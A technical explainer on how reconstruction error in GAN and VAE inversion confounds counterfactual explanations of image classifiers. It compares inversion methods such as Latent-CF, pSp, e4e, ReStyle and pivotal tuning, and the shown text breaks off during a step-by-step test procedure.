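# Reconstruction error in counterfactual explanations made with GANs and VAEs

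## How reconstruction error enters a counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual image is a picture altered so that an image classifier assigns it to a different class. It serves as an explanation because a person can compare it with the original to see which changes affected the classification. In *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning*, Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that sorts celebrity photographs into "young" and "old". They took three women's faces labelled young and searched for changes that would switch the label to "old", without letting the search alter the age attribute itself. The search added eyeglasses to all three faces. They then counted glasses in the training photographs and found them much more common among people labelled old, so the classifier had probably learned that association from its data.

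*ECINN* (2021), a method built on invertible neural networks, adapts a standard definition of a counterfactual: the classifier returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and if those values had been different "and all other variables had remained constant", it would have returned another. Its images describe the classifier, and *ECINN* does not present them as causal counterfactuals in the stricter sense. For a classifier that detects makeup, the lips, cheeks and eyes of a face may change, but the hair and background should stay the same. Reconstruction error violates the condition that the other variables remain constant.

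Reconstruction error enters a counterfactual explanation through the generative model, which must encode the photograph and then regenerate it. The simplest way to change a classifier's output is to adjust the pixels directly by gradient descent, but this tends to produce adversarial examples, whose changes are too slight for a person to see. Liu and colleagues point out that such changes cannot reveal a bias to anyone. A generative model confines the search to images that resemble its training data, and *LeapFactual* (2025), a more recent counterfactual method, gives the same reason for using one.

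### GANs and VAEs

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks in competition. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design. The generator G turns a vector of random numbers, the latent code z, into an image. The discriminator D receives both real and generated images and outputs the probability that an image is real. Training alternates between them on one objective, which D maximizes and G minimizes:

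$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

After training, the generator can make images on its own. The image changes smoothly as the code changes. When Goodfellow and colleagues interpolated between two codes, the generated digit changed gradually from one to the other. Other researchers found directions in a face generator's code space that correspond to gender or to the presence of glasses. A latent traversal moves a code along such a direction and decodes it at each step to show how the image and the classifier score change.

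The GAN objective does not train a mapping from images back to codes. Real photographs are used only as inputs to the discriminator, so training does not provide a code for a photograph someone wants explained. In *Adversarial Feature Learning*, Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl (2016) trained an encoder E alongside the generator, with a discriminator that classifies pairs of images and codes. They proved that the encoder and the generator invert each other exactly at the optimum. In their experiments, the two inverted each other only approximately and were "rarely exact inverses". A better encoder would not fully solve the problem, because there may be no code that produces the photograph. The digit generator that Liu and colleagues used has codes of ten numbers, while the digit images in its training set have 784 pixels. The generator cannot produce most arrangements of those pixels, including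 many good handwritten digits.

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, does come with an encoder. In the version that Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, described, the encoder maps an image to a Gaussian distribution over codes, with a mean and a variance for every coordinate, and a decoder maps a code drawn from that distribution back to an image. (The decoder does the generator's job, and the letter G covers both.) Training minimizes a sum of two costs, here with the weight β that later versions added:

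$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[-\log p(x|z)] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The expectation is the reconstruction loss. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures how far q, the code distribution for this image, departs from the prior p, a standard Gaussian that is the same for every image. If q equals p, the code carries no information about the image. According to *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), the code's capacity can grow only if the means for different images spread apart or the variances shrink, and either change raises the KL term. Training therefore retains a detail only if encoding it lowers the reconstruction loss by more than it raises the KL term.

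Which details go? Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents*, give the answer for a case simple enough to solve, a Gaussian source with a quadratic reconstruction cost. The variance that the encoder leaves on coordinate i follows

$$\sigma_i^2 \propto \frac{\beta}{\beta + 2c_i}$$

where c_i is the cost of an error along that coordinate. Where errors are cheap, the variance stays close to that of the prior and the code stores almost nothing. With squared pixel error on natural images, the budget goes to the few directions in which the images vary most, at the expense of the rest.

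Many VAEs now add a perceptual or adversarial term to the pixel error, which further reduces the information stored in the code. Strano and colleagues trained VAEs on face photographs and on small natural images, and a larger share of such terms lowered the KL at convergence in every configuration they tried. They warn that this loss of information may not be visible in the reconstructions. A reconstruction can therefore look convincing even when the code holds less information about the particular photograph.

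Neither the GAN's nor the VAE's training objective includes the classifier being explained. A VAE can therefore drop a faint mark covering a few pixels with little increase in its loss, no matter how heavily the classifier depends on that mark.

### Notation and image distances

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The original image |
| f(x) | The classifier score: the probability or logit for the class of interest |
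| E, G | The encoder and the generator |
| z | The latent code found for x by inversion |
| x̂ = G(z) | The reconstruction, before any edit |
| r = x − x̂ | The residual, pixel by pixel |
| z′, x′ = G(z′) | The edited code and the edited image |

Work on reconstruction often uses three distances. One is pixel distance, the squared length of the residual, ‖x − x̂‖², or a close variant. It can mislead because it treats pixels as independent. For example, the pixel distance between a picture and a blurred copy is small even though the two look very different.

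Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, proposed LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) to come closer to human judgment. It passes both images through a pretrained network, normalizes the activations y at each position, weights each channel, and takes squared differences, which it averages over the positions in a layer and sums over the layers:

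$$d(x,\hat{x}) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot (y^l_{hw} - \hat{y}^l_{hw}) \big\|_2^2$$

Here H and W are the height and width of layer l, and the weights w are fitted to people's judgments of similarity. Zhang and colleagues asked people which of two distorted patches was closer to the original. Pixel distance matched their answers 63.2% of the time. Distances from three pretrained networks did moderately better, at 67.0 to 68.9%, while people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time.

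The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, compares two sets of images. It takes the features that a network called Inception computes for each image, and then the mean m and covariance C of those features over each set:

$$d^2 = \|m_1 - m_2\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_1 + C_2 - 2(C_1 C_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A low FID means that the reconstructions, as a group, resemble real photographs, but not that any of them resembles its own original. If an inversion method shuffled the original photographs so that it returned someone else's face for each one, the FID would be zero.

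None of the three distances depends on the classifier f. In the extreme case of adversarial examples, a tiny change in pixels can change the predicted class, whereas a badly reconstructed background may leave the score unchanged. Measuring how reconstruction affected the classifier's output therefore requires running the classifier on the reconstruction.

### The pipeline, with Latent-CF as the example

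Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Latent-CF*, offered a deliberately plain method as a baseline for others. Their classifier distinguishes handwritten fours from nines. Beside it they use a separate autoencoder, an encoder and decoder without the VAE's KL term, trained on the same data. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Encode the original image: z = E(x).
2. Decode the code, score the result, and compute a loss between f(G(z)) and a target probability p, for instance 0.5 for the decision boundary.
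3. While the loss exceeds a set tolerance, take a gradient step on the code, z ← z − α∇loss, where α is the step size, then decode and score again.
4. Return the last decoded image as the counterfactual.

Latent-CF worked well on the digits by the measures Balasubramanian and colleagues chose. Plain gradient descent on the pixels changed 77.5% of them, in a noisy pattern that reached the borders of the image. Latent-CF changed 24.2%, mostly along the strokes, closing the open top of a four to make a nine. The closest competitor, a pixel-space method with five loss terms, changed 16.8% but took 15.4 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 for Latent-CF.

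The published algorithm scores the first decoded image, which is the reconstruction, and compares that score only with the target. It never computes f(x), the score on the original. If the reconstruction's score is already within the tolerance of the target, the loop does not run, and the algorithm returns the unedited reconstruction as the counterfactual explanation.

The evaluation has a similar gap, because both the heat maps and the percentage of altered pixels compare the counterfactual with the original. Any pixel that the autoencoder failed to reproduce therefore counts as one that the explanation changed, and the published figure of 24.2% does not separate edits from reconstruction error. The pixel-space methods start from x itself and have no reconstruction error, so the comparison may understate how sparse Latent-CF's edits are.

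Liu and colleagues handle the original differently. They search a GAN's latent codes (or its named attributes) for an image that minimizes

$$\lambda \cdot \mathrm{loss}\big(f(x'), c'\big) + \|x - x'\|$$

where c′ is the target class and λ sets the balance. The penalty measures distance from the original, which sounds like a safeguard. But it is already above zero at the unedited code whenever the reconstruction is imperfect, and a gradient step can reduce it by repairing the reconstruction as well as by restraining the edit. Repair and edit then proceed along one path, with no point at which to separate them. *Looking in the mirror* (2025), a paper on faithful counterfactuals, raises a related concern about another latent-space method: an external encoder that is not aligned with the classifier may introduce bias.

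### Reconstruction shift and edit effect

The remedy for the missing comparison starts with one extra run of the classifier, on x̂. The total change in score then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{f(x') - f(x)}_{\text{total change}} = \underbrace{f(\hat{x}) - f(x)}_{\text{reconstruction shift}} + \underbrace{f(x') - f(\hat{x})}_{\text{edit effect}}$$

This equation holds for every classifier, generative model and edit, because f(x̂) cancels on the right-hand side.

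In a hypothetical example, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 gives an original image a disease probability of 0.62 and so calls it positive. The reconstruction scores 0.48 and the edited image 0.30. A reader shown only the original and the counterfactual will credit the visible edit with both the 0.32 fall in probability and the change of class. But the reconstruction shift is 0.48 − 0.62 = −0.14, and the edit effect is 0.30 − 0.48 = −0.18. Reconstruction therefore caused about 44% of the fall and changed the class to negative before any edit was made, and the edit only lowered the probability further.

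The percentage attributed to reconstruction depends on the scale. In this case it is 43% in logits (the logarithm of the odds), nearly the same as in probability, because the scores lie near the middle of the scale. The two percentages differ more when scores are near 0 or 1. With scores of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.40, reconstruction accounts for 15% of the change in probability and 48% of the change in logit. A percentage also makes no sense if the two parts have opposite signs. If the reconstruction had scored 0.72, the shift would be +0.10 and the edit effect −0.42, so the total of −0.32 would understate the effect of the edit. It is safer to report the two differences and state the scale.

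The shift also changes the edit, because Latent-CF stops searching when the decoded image reaches the target score. With a target of 0.30, the search in the invented case has to change the score by only 0.18, instead of the 0.32 needed from the original. A shift away from the target would lengthen the search instead. The gradient also describes the classifier's behaviour around the reconstruction, which may differ from its behaviour around the original. The size of these shifts in practice has to be measured, and it can be small. *PRISM* (2025), a diffusion-based method for medical images, reports logit changes close to zero on unedited inversions.

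Reconstruction error is a confound here in the ordinary experimental sense. Two things differ between the original and the counterfactual, and the explanation interprets only one of them. In pixels,

$$x' - x = (x' - \hat{x}) - r$$

so the visible difference combines the edit with the removal of the residual. A comparison of x with x′ cannot tell which of them moved the score. A comparison of x̂ with x′ can, because neither image contains the residual and only the edit differs. What it measures, though, is the classifier's response to the edit on an image that has already lost some detail. Classifiers are not linear, and the same edit made to the intact photograph could move the score by a different amount.

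## Inverting a real image: encoders, optimization and hybrids

How much of a photograph survives reconstruction depends on which images the generator can make and on how well the inversion searches among them. For any distance d between images, the error of a reconstruction G(z) splits accordingly:

$$d(x, G(z)) = \underbrace{\min_{u}\, d(x, G(u))}_{\text{generator's limit}} + \underbrace{d(x, G(z)) - \min_{u}\, d(x, G(u))}_{\text{search error}}$$

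The generator's limit is the distance from the photograph to the nearest image the generator can produce from any permitted code. The search error is the additional distance that results when the inversion finds a worse code. A better encoder or a longer optimization reduces only the search error. Lowering the limit requires permitting more codes or changing the generator, and both can make the image harder to edit.

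### StyleGAN's latent spaces

Most of the standard inversion methods date from 2019 to 2021 and use StyleGAN, a GAN that makes realistic faces of 1024 × 1024 pixels. StyleGAN draws a code of 512 numbers from a Gaussian. These codes form the space Z. A small mapping network converts each code into another vector of 512 numbers, w, and the possible values of w form the space W. The generator receives a copy of w at each of 18 inputs. The early inputs control coarse structure such as pose, and the late ones control colour and texture.

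Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, tried to invert photographs into W but did not get reasonable results. They then let the 18 copies of the W vector differ from one another. A code in this extended space, W+, has 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers. The lowest reconstruction error the generator could reach fell so far that a StyleGAN trained only on human faces could reproduce cats, cars and paintings. Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, point out that a code in W+ can depart from W in two ways: the 18 vectors can differ from each other, and each can be a vector the mapping network never produces.

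Two more spaces lie further inside the generator. In each layer, a learned linear map turns the layer's copy of w into one scale per channel. These scales make up StyleSpace, where single components often control one attribute or one region of the image. Feature space F consists of the generator's intermediate feature maps, which hold separate values for each location. A code in F can therefore record where an earring is, whereas a vector in W+ acts on whole channels. The survey *Image Inversion* (2025) describes StyleFeatureEditor, a 2024 method that trains one network to invert images into such features and another to edit them.

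Larger spaces reconstruct better because they give the search more numbers to adjust. They edit worse because StyleGAN's generator was trained with codes from W, and an arbitrary set of 18 vectors may be unlike anything it received in training. Such a set can match the photograph while the codes around it produce distorted images. Tov and colleagues demonstrated this with a generated car whose code in W they already had. They inverted the picture into the unrestricted version of W+, and the resulting code closely reproduced it. The same edits then gave plausible cars from the original code and warped ones from the inverted code.

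Abdal and colleagues report an extreme case with images of cats and cars. When they interpolated between the codes of two non-face images, outlines of human faces appeared halfway. They conjecture that the generator's early layers still generate a face and the later layers overwrite it. A counterfactual made by latent traversal passes through codes near the inverted one. If those codes produce artifacts, the classifier score may change because of them.

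A large latent space also helps with explanation because it can preserve unusual features. Abdal and colleagues erased the eyes, nose or mouth from photographs, and inversion into W+ reproduced the gaps instead of filling them in. Inversion into W would be more likely to produce an ordinary face. This matters when a classifier detects abnormalities, because a generator that restores normal anatomy removes the evidence for the classifier's decision.

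### Trained encoders

Richardson, Alaluf and colleagues (2020), in *Encoding in Style*, trained an encoder named pSp to predict all 18 vectors of a W+ code in one pass:

1. A convolutional network computes feature maps of the photograph at three resolutions.
2. Eighteen small networks each turn one of these maps into a vector of 512 numbers. The coarsest map supplies the first three vectors, the middle map the next four, and the finest map the rest.
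3. The encoder adds the generator's average code, w̄, so that it has to predict only how this face departs from the average.
4. The generator, whose weights stay fixed, decodes the sum: x̂ = G(E(x) + w̄).

The training loss has four terms:

$$\lambda_1\|x-\hat{x}\|_2 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\hat{x}) + \lambda_3\big(1-\langle R(x),R(\hat{x})\rangle\big) + \lambda_4\|E(x)-\bar{w}\|_2$$

R is a face recognition network, and the third term penalizes a reconstruction that R would classify as a different person. The last term pulls the code toward the average, which improves image quality but favours typical faces over unusual ones.

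Richardson and colleagues found that inverting an image took 0.105 seconds with pSp and 182.1 seconds with per-image optimization. The optimization was more accurate, with a mean squared pixel error of 0.02, compared with 0.03 for pSp, and an LPIPS distance of 0.11, compared with 0.17. They also measured identity similarity with a second recognition network not used in training, and the optimization scored 0.77 and pSp 0.56.

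The most instructive result for counterfactuals came from removing the recognition term. The pixel error and the LPIPS distance stayed at 0.03 and 0.17, but identity similarity fell from 0.56 to 0.19. Two encoders with the same image distances therefore produced reconstructions to which a third network responded very differently. The classifier under study is also such a network. (A loss can include it directly, which is the subject of a later section.)

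Alaluf, Patashnik and Cohen-Or (2021), in *ReStyle*, replaced the single pass with a series of corrections. The procedure starts from the average code. At each step the encoder receives the photograph together with the current reconstruction and predicts a change to the code:

$$\Delta_t = E\big(x, G(w_t)\big), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \Delta_t$$

Alaluf and colleagues trained ReStyle with five steps per batch, applying the loss of pSp or e4e (an encoder described below) at every step, and evaluated it with up to ten. Early steps mainly changed the background and pose, and later steps refined the eyes and hair with progressively smaller changes. On faces, optimization took about 20 times as long to match ReStyle's identity similarity, but surpassed it when given more time. ReStyle's first output can be worse than an ordinary encoder's, so stopping after one step loses the benefit of refinement.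 In explanation work, running the classifier on each intermediate image shows whether the classifier's output has stabilized along with the image.

Encoders typically lose details that are rare in the training data, starting with background, accessories and lettering. In the ReStyle comparison, the single-pass encoders blurred a shirt collar, a car's badge and its number plate, all of which ReStyle preserved better. A classifier that distinguishes makes of car could well depend on the badge.

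### Optimizing the code for each image

Per-image optimization needs no encoder. The version of Abdal and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Start from the average code if the photograph shows a face, or from a random code for other subjects.
2. Generate the image and compute its loss against the photograph.
3. Take a gradient step on the code, leaving the generator unchanged.
4. Repeat for 5,000 steps.

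The loss combines pixels with features from VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \sum_{j=1}^{4}\frac{1}{N_j}\|\phi_j(G(w))-\phi_j(x)\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{N}\|G(w)-x\|_2^2$$

Here φ_j is the output of one of four VGG layers, N_j is its size, and N is the number of pixel values. Using pixel error alone smoothed away facial detail and pulled non-face images toward the average face. The full procedure took just under seven minutes per image on a high-end graphics card of the time. The loss levelled off after about 1,000 steps for a face but took nearly all 5,000 for a painting. A step count chosen for typical images can therefore leave a large search error on unusual ones.

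Even the good face reconstructions were slightly smooth and lacked minor details. One reason is that VGG works at low resolution, so Abdal and colleagues shrank both images to 256 × 256 before computing the feature term. Each pixel then covers 16 of the original ones, and only the pixel term is sensitive to finer detail.

The pixel term gives a small mark very little weight. Suppose a mark covers 0.1% of an image and differs from its surroundings by 0.5 in pixel value. Erasing it adds 0.001 × 0.5² = 0.00025 to the mean squared error. That is one eightieth of the 0.02 that Richardson and colleagues measured for optimization, and too small to show in a table rounded to two decimals.

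Abdal and colleagues also ran a test that isolates the search error. They inverted a photograph, inverted the resulting reconstruction, and repeated this seven times. From the second round on, the generator could reproduce the input exactly, because it had just produced that image from a code. Each round still lost more detail, which they suspect was due to slow convergence around a local optimum.

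The method also depends on alignment. Shifting a face sideways by 140 to 160 pixels could prevent a valid reconstruction, and enlarged, shrunken or rotated faces came out blurred. Researchers who invert photographs or scans should align them the same way as the generator's training images.

Optimization can also fit an image too closely, because it will move to any code that lowers the loss. Tov and colleagues reconstructed a face almost perfectly by optimizing in W+, but an age edit on the resulting code worked poorly.

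### Starting from an encoder and then optimizing

The starting point matters because the loss has many local minima. In *Generative Visual Manipulation on the Natural Image Manifold*, Zhu, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016) used an earlier GAN and needed more than 100 attempts per photograph to get a stable reconstruction from random starting codes. They trained an encoder on the same reconstruction loss, which combined pixels with features from a classification network, and started the optimization from its prediction. The encoder alone often avoided poor minima. They suggest that this is because similar images share its weights, so the loss on one image carries information about others. A few optimization steps then improved its output.

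A good start does not keep the code in a region that edits well, since the optimization remains free to leave. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Real Image Editing*, added a penalty for leaving:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|x-G(z)\|_2 + \lambda_1\|\phi(x)-\phi(G(z))\|_2 + \lambda_2\|z-E(G(z))\|_2$$

The last term encodes the current reconstruction again and measures how far the result lies from the current code. It is small as long as the optimization stays among codes that the encoder would produce. Earlier encoders were trained only on generated images, to recover their known codes. Zhu and colleagues trained theirs on real photographs, with the generator fixed and a discriminator that penalized unrealistic reconstructions. They inverted into a space they call W, but it has a separate code for each layer and is usually called W+.

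They compared the methods on 500 faces:

| Method | Time per image | Pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on generated images | 0.008 s | 0.507 |
| Encoder trained on real photographs | 0.017 s | 0.062 |
| The same encoder, then penalized optimization | 8 s | 0.030 |
| Optimization alone | 290 s | 0.026 |

On faces, plain optimization had lower pixel error than the hybrid, although Zhu and colleagues describe their method as ahead on every metric. On photographs of towers, the hybrid had the lower error, at 0.052 against 0.068. Their stronger result comes from inverting 7,000 faces and testing whether a flat boundary in the latent space could separate the codes by age, gender, eyeglasses and pose. The boundaries classified the hybrid's codes better than those from plain optimization, so an edit that moves one of the hybrid's codes across such a boundary is more likely to have the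 intended effect.

The penalty makes it harder to recover details that the encoder misses, which is a drawback for counterfactuals. Suppose the optimization changes the code to add a small lesion, but the encoder is insensitive to lesions of that size. Encoding the new image then returns the old code, and the penalty rises. *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) varied the encoder's structure, the starting point and the inversion space, and again found a trade-off between reconstruction quality and editing.

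### Measuring the trade-off: the e4e experiment

Tov and colleagues aimed to control and measure the trade-off. Their encoder, e4e ("encoder for editing"), builds on pSp but keeps its codes close to W. It predicts one vector w and 17 offsets, which give the full code (w, w + Δ₁, …, w + Δ₁₇). Training adds two losses. One penalizes large offsets to keep the 18 vectors similar. The other comes from a discriminator that compares each vector with real outputs of the mapping network to keep it inside W. The encoder predicts only w for the first 20,000 training steps, then adds the offsets one at a time, from the coarse layers to the fine.

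Tov and colleagues compared e4e with the same encoder trained without these two losses, which for faces is pSp. The losses brought the codes closer to W, and the spread among the 18 vectors fell from 325 to 20. When the researchers generated faces from 5,000 known codes in W and encoded them again, the average distance from the true code was 365 for pSp and 58 for e4e.

They then measured distortion, meaning the distance between photograph and reconstruction, and asked 87 people to choose the more realistic image in side-by-side comparisons. (In each pair of distances, the plain encoder comes first and e4e second. The user study covered only faces, cars and horses.)

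| Images | Pixel distance | LPIPS | Chose e4e's reconstruction | Chose e4e's edited image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.03 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.23 | 56.3% | 85.7% |
| Cars | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 74.3% | 81.7% |
| Horses | 0.11 → 0.16 | 0.36 → 0.45 | 93.5% | 86.5% |
| Cats | 0.10 → 0.14 | 0.41 → 0.48 | – | – |
| Churches | 0.09 → 0.13 | 0.32 → 0.40 | – | – |

Distortion rose in every domain except cars, and people clearly preferred e4e's edits. For edited faces, however, the plain encoder had the better FID, 62 against 81 for e4e (lower is better). Tov and colleagues conclude that FID does not match human judgment here, partly because distortion affects the score. They also interpolated from pSp's code to e4e's code for the same photograph. Fidelity fell and realism rose gradually, so a user can choose a balance between the two.

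A further measure, latent editing consistency, tests whether an edit can be undone. Encode an image, apply an edit T to the code, decode, encode the result, and reverse the edit. The measure is the distance from the code at the start:

$$\mathrm{LEC} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big\| E(x) - T^{-1}\big(E(G(T(E(x))))\big) \Big\|_2$$

The score fell from 54.7 to 22.3 on faces and from 135.2 to 48.9 on cars. But the calculation starts from E(x), so it excludes anything the first encoding lost. An encoder that inverted every generated image exactly would score zero even if it removed the glasses from every photograph.

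The experiment is good evidence that codes near W give more realistic edits, but weaker evidence that e4e suits counterfactual explanation, because the 87 people judged realism without reference to a classifier. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a white horse, the plain encoder kept the saddle but distorted the head, while e4e produced a realistic head but lost fidelity elsewhere. Most viewers would prefer the e4e picture, but a classifier that detects saddles may well give the plain encoder's picture a score closer to the original's.

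### Tuning the generator around a fixed code

An alternative is to keep a code that edits well and change the generator until that code reproduces the photograph. *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021) does this in three steps:

1. Invert the photograph by an existing method to obtain a code, the pivot w_p.
2. Hold the pivot fixed and adjust the generator's weights θ by gradient descent to minimize

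$$\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x, G(w_p;\theta)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_2\big(x, G(w_p;\theta)\big)$$

3. Edit the pivot in the usual way and decode it with the tuned generator.

The pivot must already resemble the photograph. Tuning around a random code or the average code failed to converge. The same procedure can tune one generator on several photographs at once, each with its own pivot. Tuning requires optimizing the weights of a whole network in addition to the initial inversion. *HyperStyle* (2021) avoids this per-image optimization by training a second network, called a hypernetwork, to predict the changes to the generator's weights for a new photograph.

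Generator tuning lowers the generator's limit at one point in the latent space, the pivot, and the loss above is measured only there. If tuning restores a mole on someone's cheek, the mole should move with the cheek when an edit turns the head, but a perfect reconstruction at the pivot does not guarantee this. The edited image can therefore lose the restored detail even when the reconstruction shift is very small, and the edit effect then includes its disappearance.

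Tuning also gives each image or group of images its own generator. The reconstruction and the edited image must come from the same tuned weights, or the difference between them will include the effects of tuning. Comparisons across photographs also need care, because a latent direction that changed age in the original generator may have a slightly different effect in each tuned copy.

### Finding a code with a VAE

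A VAE's encoder returns a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so more than one latent code z could be decoded for the same image. The simplest choice is the posterior mean, z = μ(x). It gives the same reconstruction and classifier score every time, which makes it suitable for comparing a reconstruction with an edit.

The alternative is to sample, z = μ + σ ⊙ ε, with ε drawn from a standard Gaussian, as the VAE does in training. Each draw gives a slightly different reconstruction and a different score. Writing g(z) = f(G(z)) for the score of a decoded code, a Taylor expansion for small σ gives

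$$\mathrm{Var}[g(z)] \approx \sum_i \sigma_i^2\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i}\right)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[g(z)] \approx g(\mu) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sigma_i^2\,\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial z_i^2}$$

The left-hand formula shows when sampling is informative. If the classifier is sensitive to one of the high-variance coordinates that Strano and colleagues describe, its scores will vary across samples. For instance, if σ = 0.9 and the logit changes linearly by 0.5 per unit, that coordinate alone gives the logit a standard deviation of 0.45. Near the decision boundary this is about 0.11 in probability, enough to change the predicted class of many images. Scoring only the posterior mean would hide that uncertainty. The right-hand formula shows that the average score over samples also differs from the score at the mean wherever g is curved.

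Anyone who samples should use the same ε for the reconstruction and the edited image. With separate draws, part of the difference between them comes from random noise, not the edit.

Refining the code by optimization removes a different error. One encoder network has to serve every image, and its μ is rarely the best code for a particular one. Starting from μ, gradient descent can minimize

$$-\log p(x|z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|_2^2$$

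which finds the most probable code given the image, under the standard Gaussian prior. For a Gaussian decoder with fixed variance, the first term is squared pixel error up to a scale and a constant. The second keeps the code in the region where the decoder had training data. Without it, the refinement can drift into codes that match the image and edit badly, as happens in W+. The refinement leaves the generator's limit as it was: if the decoder cannot draw a thin fracture line, no code will produce one. In a method like Latent-CF, the refinement would fit between encoding the image and starting the counterfactual search.

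### How large should the code be?

Someone who trains an autoencoder for explanations also chooses the size of the code, the bottleneck. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, varied it for chest X-rays. They used a plain autoencoder, as Latent-CF does, and trained it on four X-ray datasets with a mixture of squared and absolute pixel error. To explain a classifier, they encode an X-ray and shift the code along the gradient of the score:

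$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda\,\frac{\partial f(G(z))}{\partial z}$$

Decoding the code for a range of λ gives a short animation in which the predicted disease grows or recedes.

The test case was cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. With a large bottleneck, the animation showed spotty changes in the region of the heart that did not clearly vary the pathology. With a smaller one, the heart itself changed size, but when the bottleneck was too small, the reconstructions lost small features such as the ribs. Cohen and colleagues chose a bottleneck of 4,608 numbers for images of 224 × 224 pixels, about 9% of the pixel count.

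A short derivation suggests why a more accurate autoencoder can give a worse explanation. For a small λ, the change in the image is approximately

$$x' - \hat{x} \approx \lambda\, J J^{\top} \nabla f(\hat{x})$$

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the decoded pixels with respect to the code. If the autoencoder had a code as large as the image and simply copied every pixel, JJᵀ would be the identity. The edit would then be a step along the pixel gradient, as in an adversarial example. A narrow bottleneck permits only pixel patterns that the decoder has learned to draw, such as the outline of a heart. The spotty changes are what one would expect from a code large enough to let much of the raw gradient through, although the experiment did not test this explanation directly.

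The evidence is thin. Cohen and colleagues judged the animations by eye, for one classifier and one disease. They also measured how well the changed regions overlapped with boxes that experts had drawn around the heart. In the main text, they report that larger bottlenecks gave higher overlap even though the animations were worse, but in the appendix, which plots the results for ten images, they find no strong trend. Late in training, the overlap fell while the reconstruction error was still improving. They infer that reconstruction error is a useful guide only at first, and that fitting the last small details probably hurts control over the large features.

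The right bottleneck size also depends on the classifier. Losing the ribs may do little harm to an explanation of a heart-size classifier, but it would ruin an explanation of a rib-fracture detector. Cohen and colleagues tuned their bottleneck to the pathologies they studied and warn that it may not represent others.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Image Inversion* still lists the trade-off between fidelity, editability and computation as the main difficulty of GAN inversion. *MambaStyle* (2025), an encoder for StyleGAN, reduces it in the examples it presents. It reconstructs flowers in a woman's hair and preserves a hat through an edit, where earlier encoders got the hat's shape and colour wrong. It also keeps the background of faces and the size and colour of cars. pSp and e4e tend to lose these kinds of detail, so MambaStyle is a reasonable candidate for new work with StyleGAN. But similar-looking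 examples do not establish that a classifier's scores stay the same, and the pSp experiment with the recognition loss is a reason not to assume that they do.

The choice between an encoder and optimization still depends partly on the time available. *Advancing Facial Stylization through Semantic Preservation Constraint and Pseudo-Paired Supervision* (2025) inverts incoming faces into W with a modified pSp encoder because its method has to run in real time. It optimizes the codes of its reference images, which it can compute once and store. A counterfactual study that explains a few dozen images doesn't have to run in real time, so it can spend minutes on each.

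Some of the newest work replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many steps. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses an inversion that stores the noise needed at every step, which guarantees an exact reconstruction of the original. It contrasts this with DDIM inversion, a deterministic method that smooths the image and loses fine detail. Diffusion inversion also has a version of the trade-off, since a setting in *SSI-DM* (2026) causes visible artifacts when it is too small and makes the image drift away from the original when it is too large.

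### Choosing an inversion for a classifier

A classifier's input size partly determines which reconstruction errors affect its score. If the classifier shrinks every image to 224 × 224 pixels, detail that disappears at that size cannot change the score, so the inversion does not need to reproduce it.

| Choice | In favour, when a classifier judges | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder close to W (e4e) | Edits stay realistic, so changes in score are less likely to come from artifacts | Drops more of the individual image, possibly including the evidence the classifier uses |
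| Encoder into W+ (pSp, ReStyle) | Fast enough to test thousands of images; ReStyle's steps show whether the score has settled | Good image distances can hide a large change in another network's response |
| Optimization in W+ | Lowest pixel error on faces; reproduces abnormal features | Takes minutes per image; edits can warp; small marks barely affect the loss |
| Encoder, then penalized optimization | Nearly as accurate on faces in seconds; attributes are easier to separate in the codes | The penalty opposes details that the encoder misses |
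| Tuned generator | Restores detail without moving the code away from where it edits well | The restored detail may not survive the edit; generators differ between images |
| VAE, posterior mean | The score is repeatable | Hides how much the score depends on detail that the code leaves open |
| VAE, sampled codes | Shows that dependence as a spread of scores | Needs many draws, and the same draw for reconstruction and edit |
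| VAE, refined code | Removes error due to the encoder | Cannot restore what the decoder is unable to draw |
| Small bottleneck | Edits are large and visible | Can delete whole structures, such as ribs |
| Large bottleneck | Keeps more of the original image | Edits can turn into scattered spots that are hard to interpret |

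## Testing the classifier on unedited reconstructions

Before making counterfactuals with a chosen inversion method, a researcher should run the classifier on unedited reconstructions:

1. Set aside images that played no part in training the classifier, the encoder or the generator.
2. Invert each image with the settings that the counterfactual method will use, including the alignment, the number of optimization steps and, for a VAE, the choice between the posterior mean and a sample.
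3. Decode the code without changing it.
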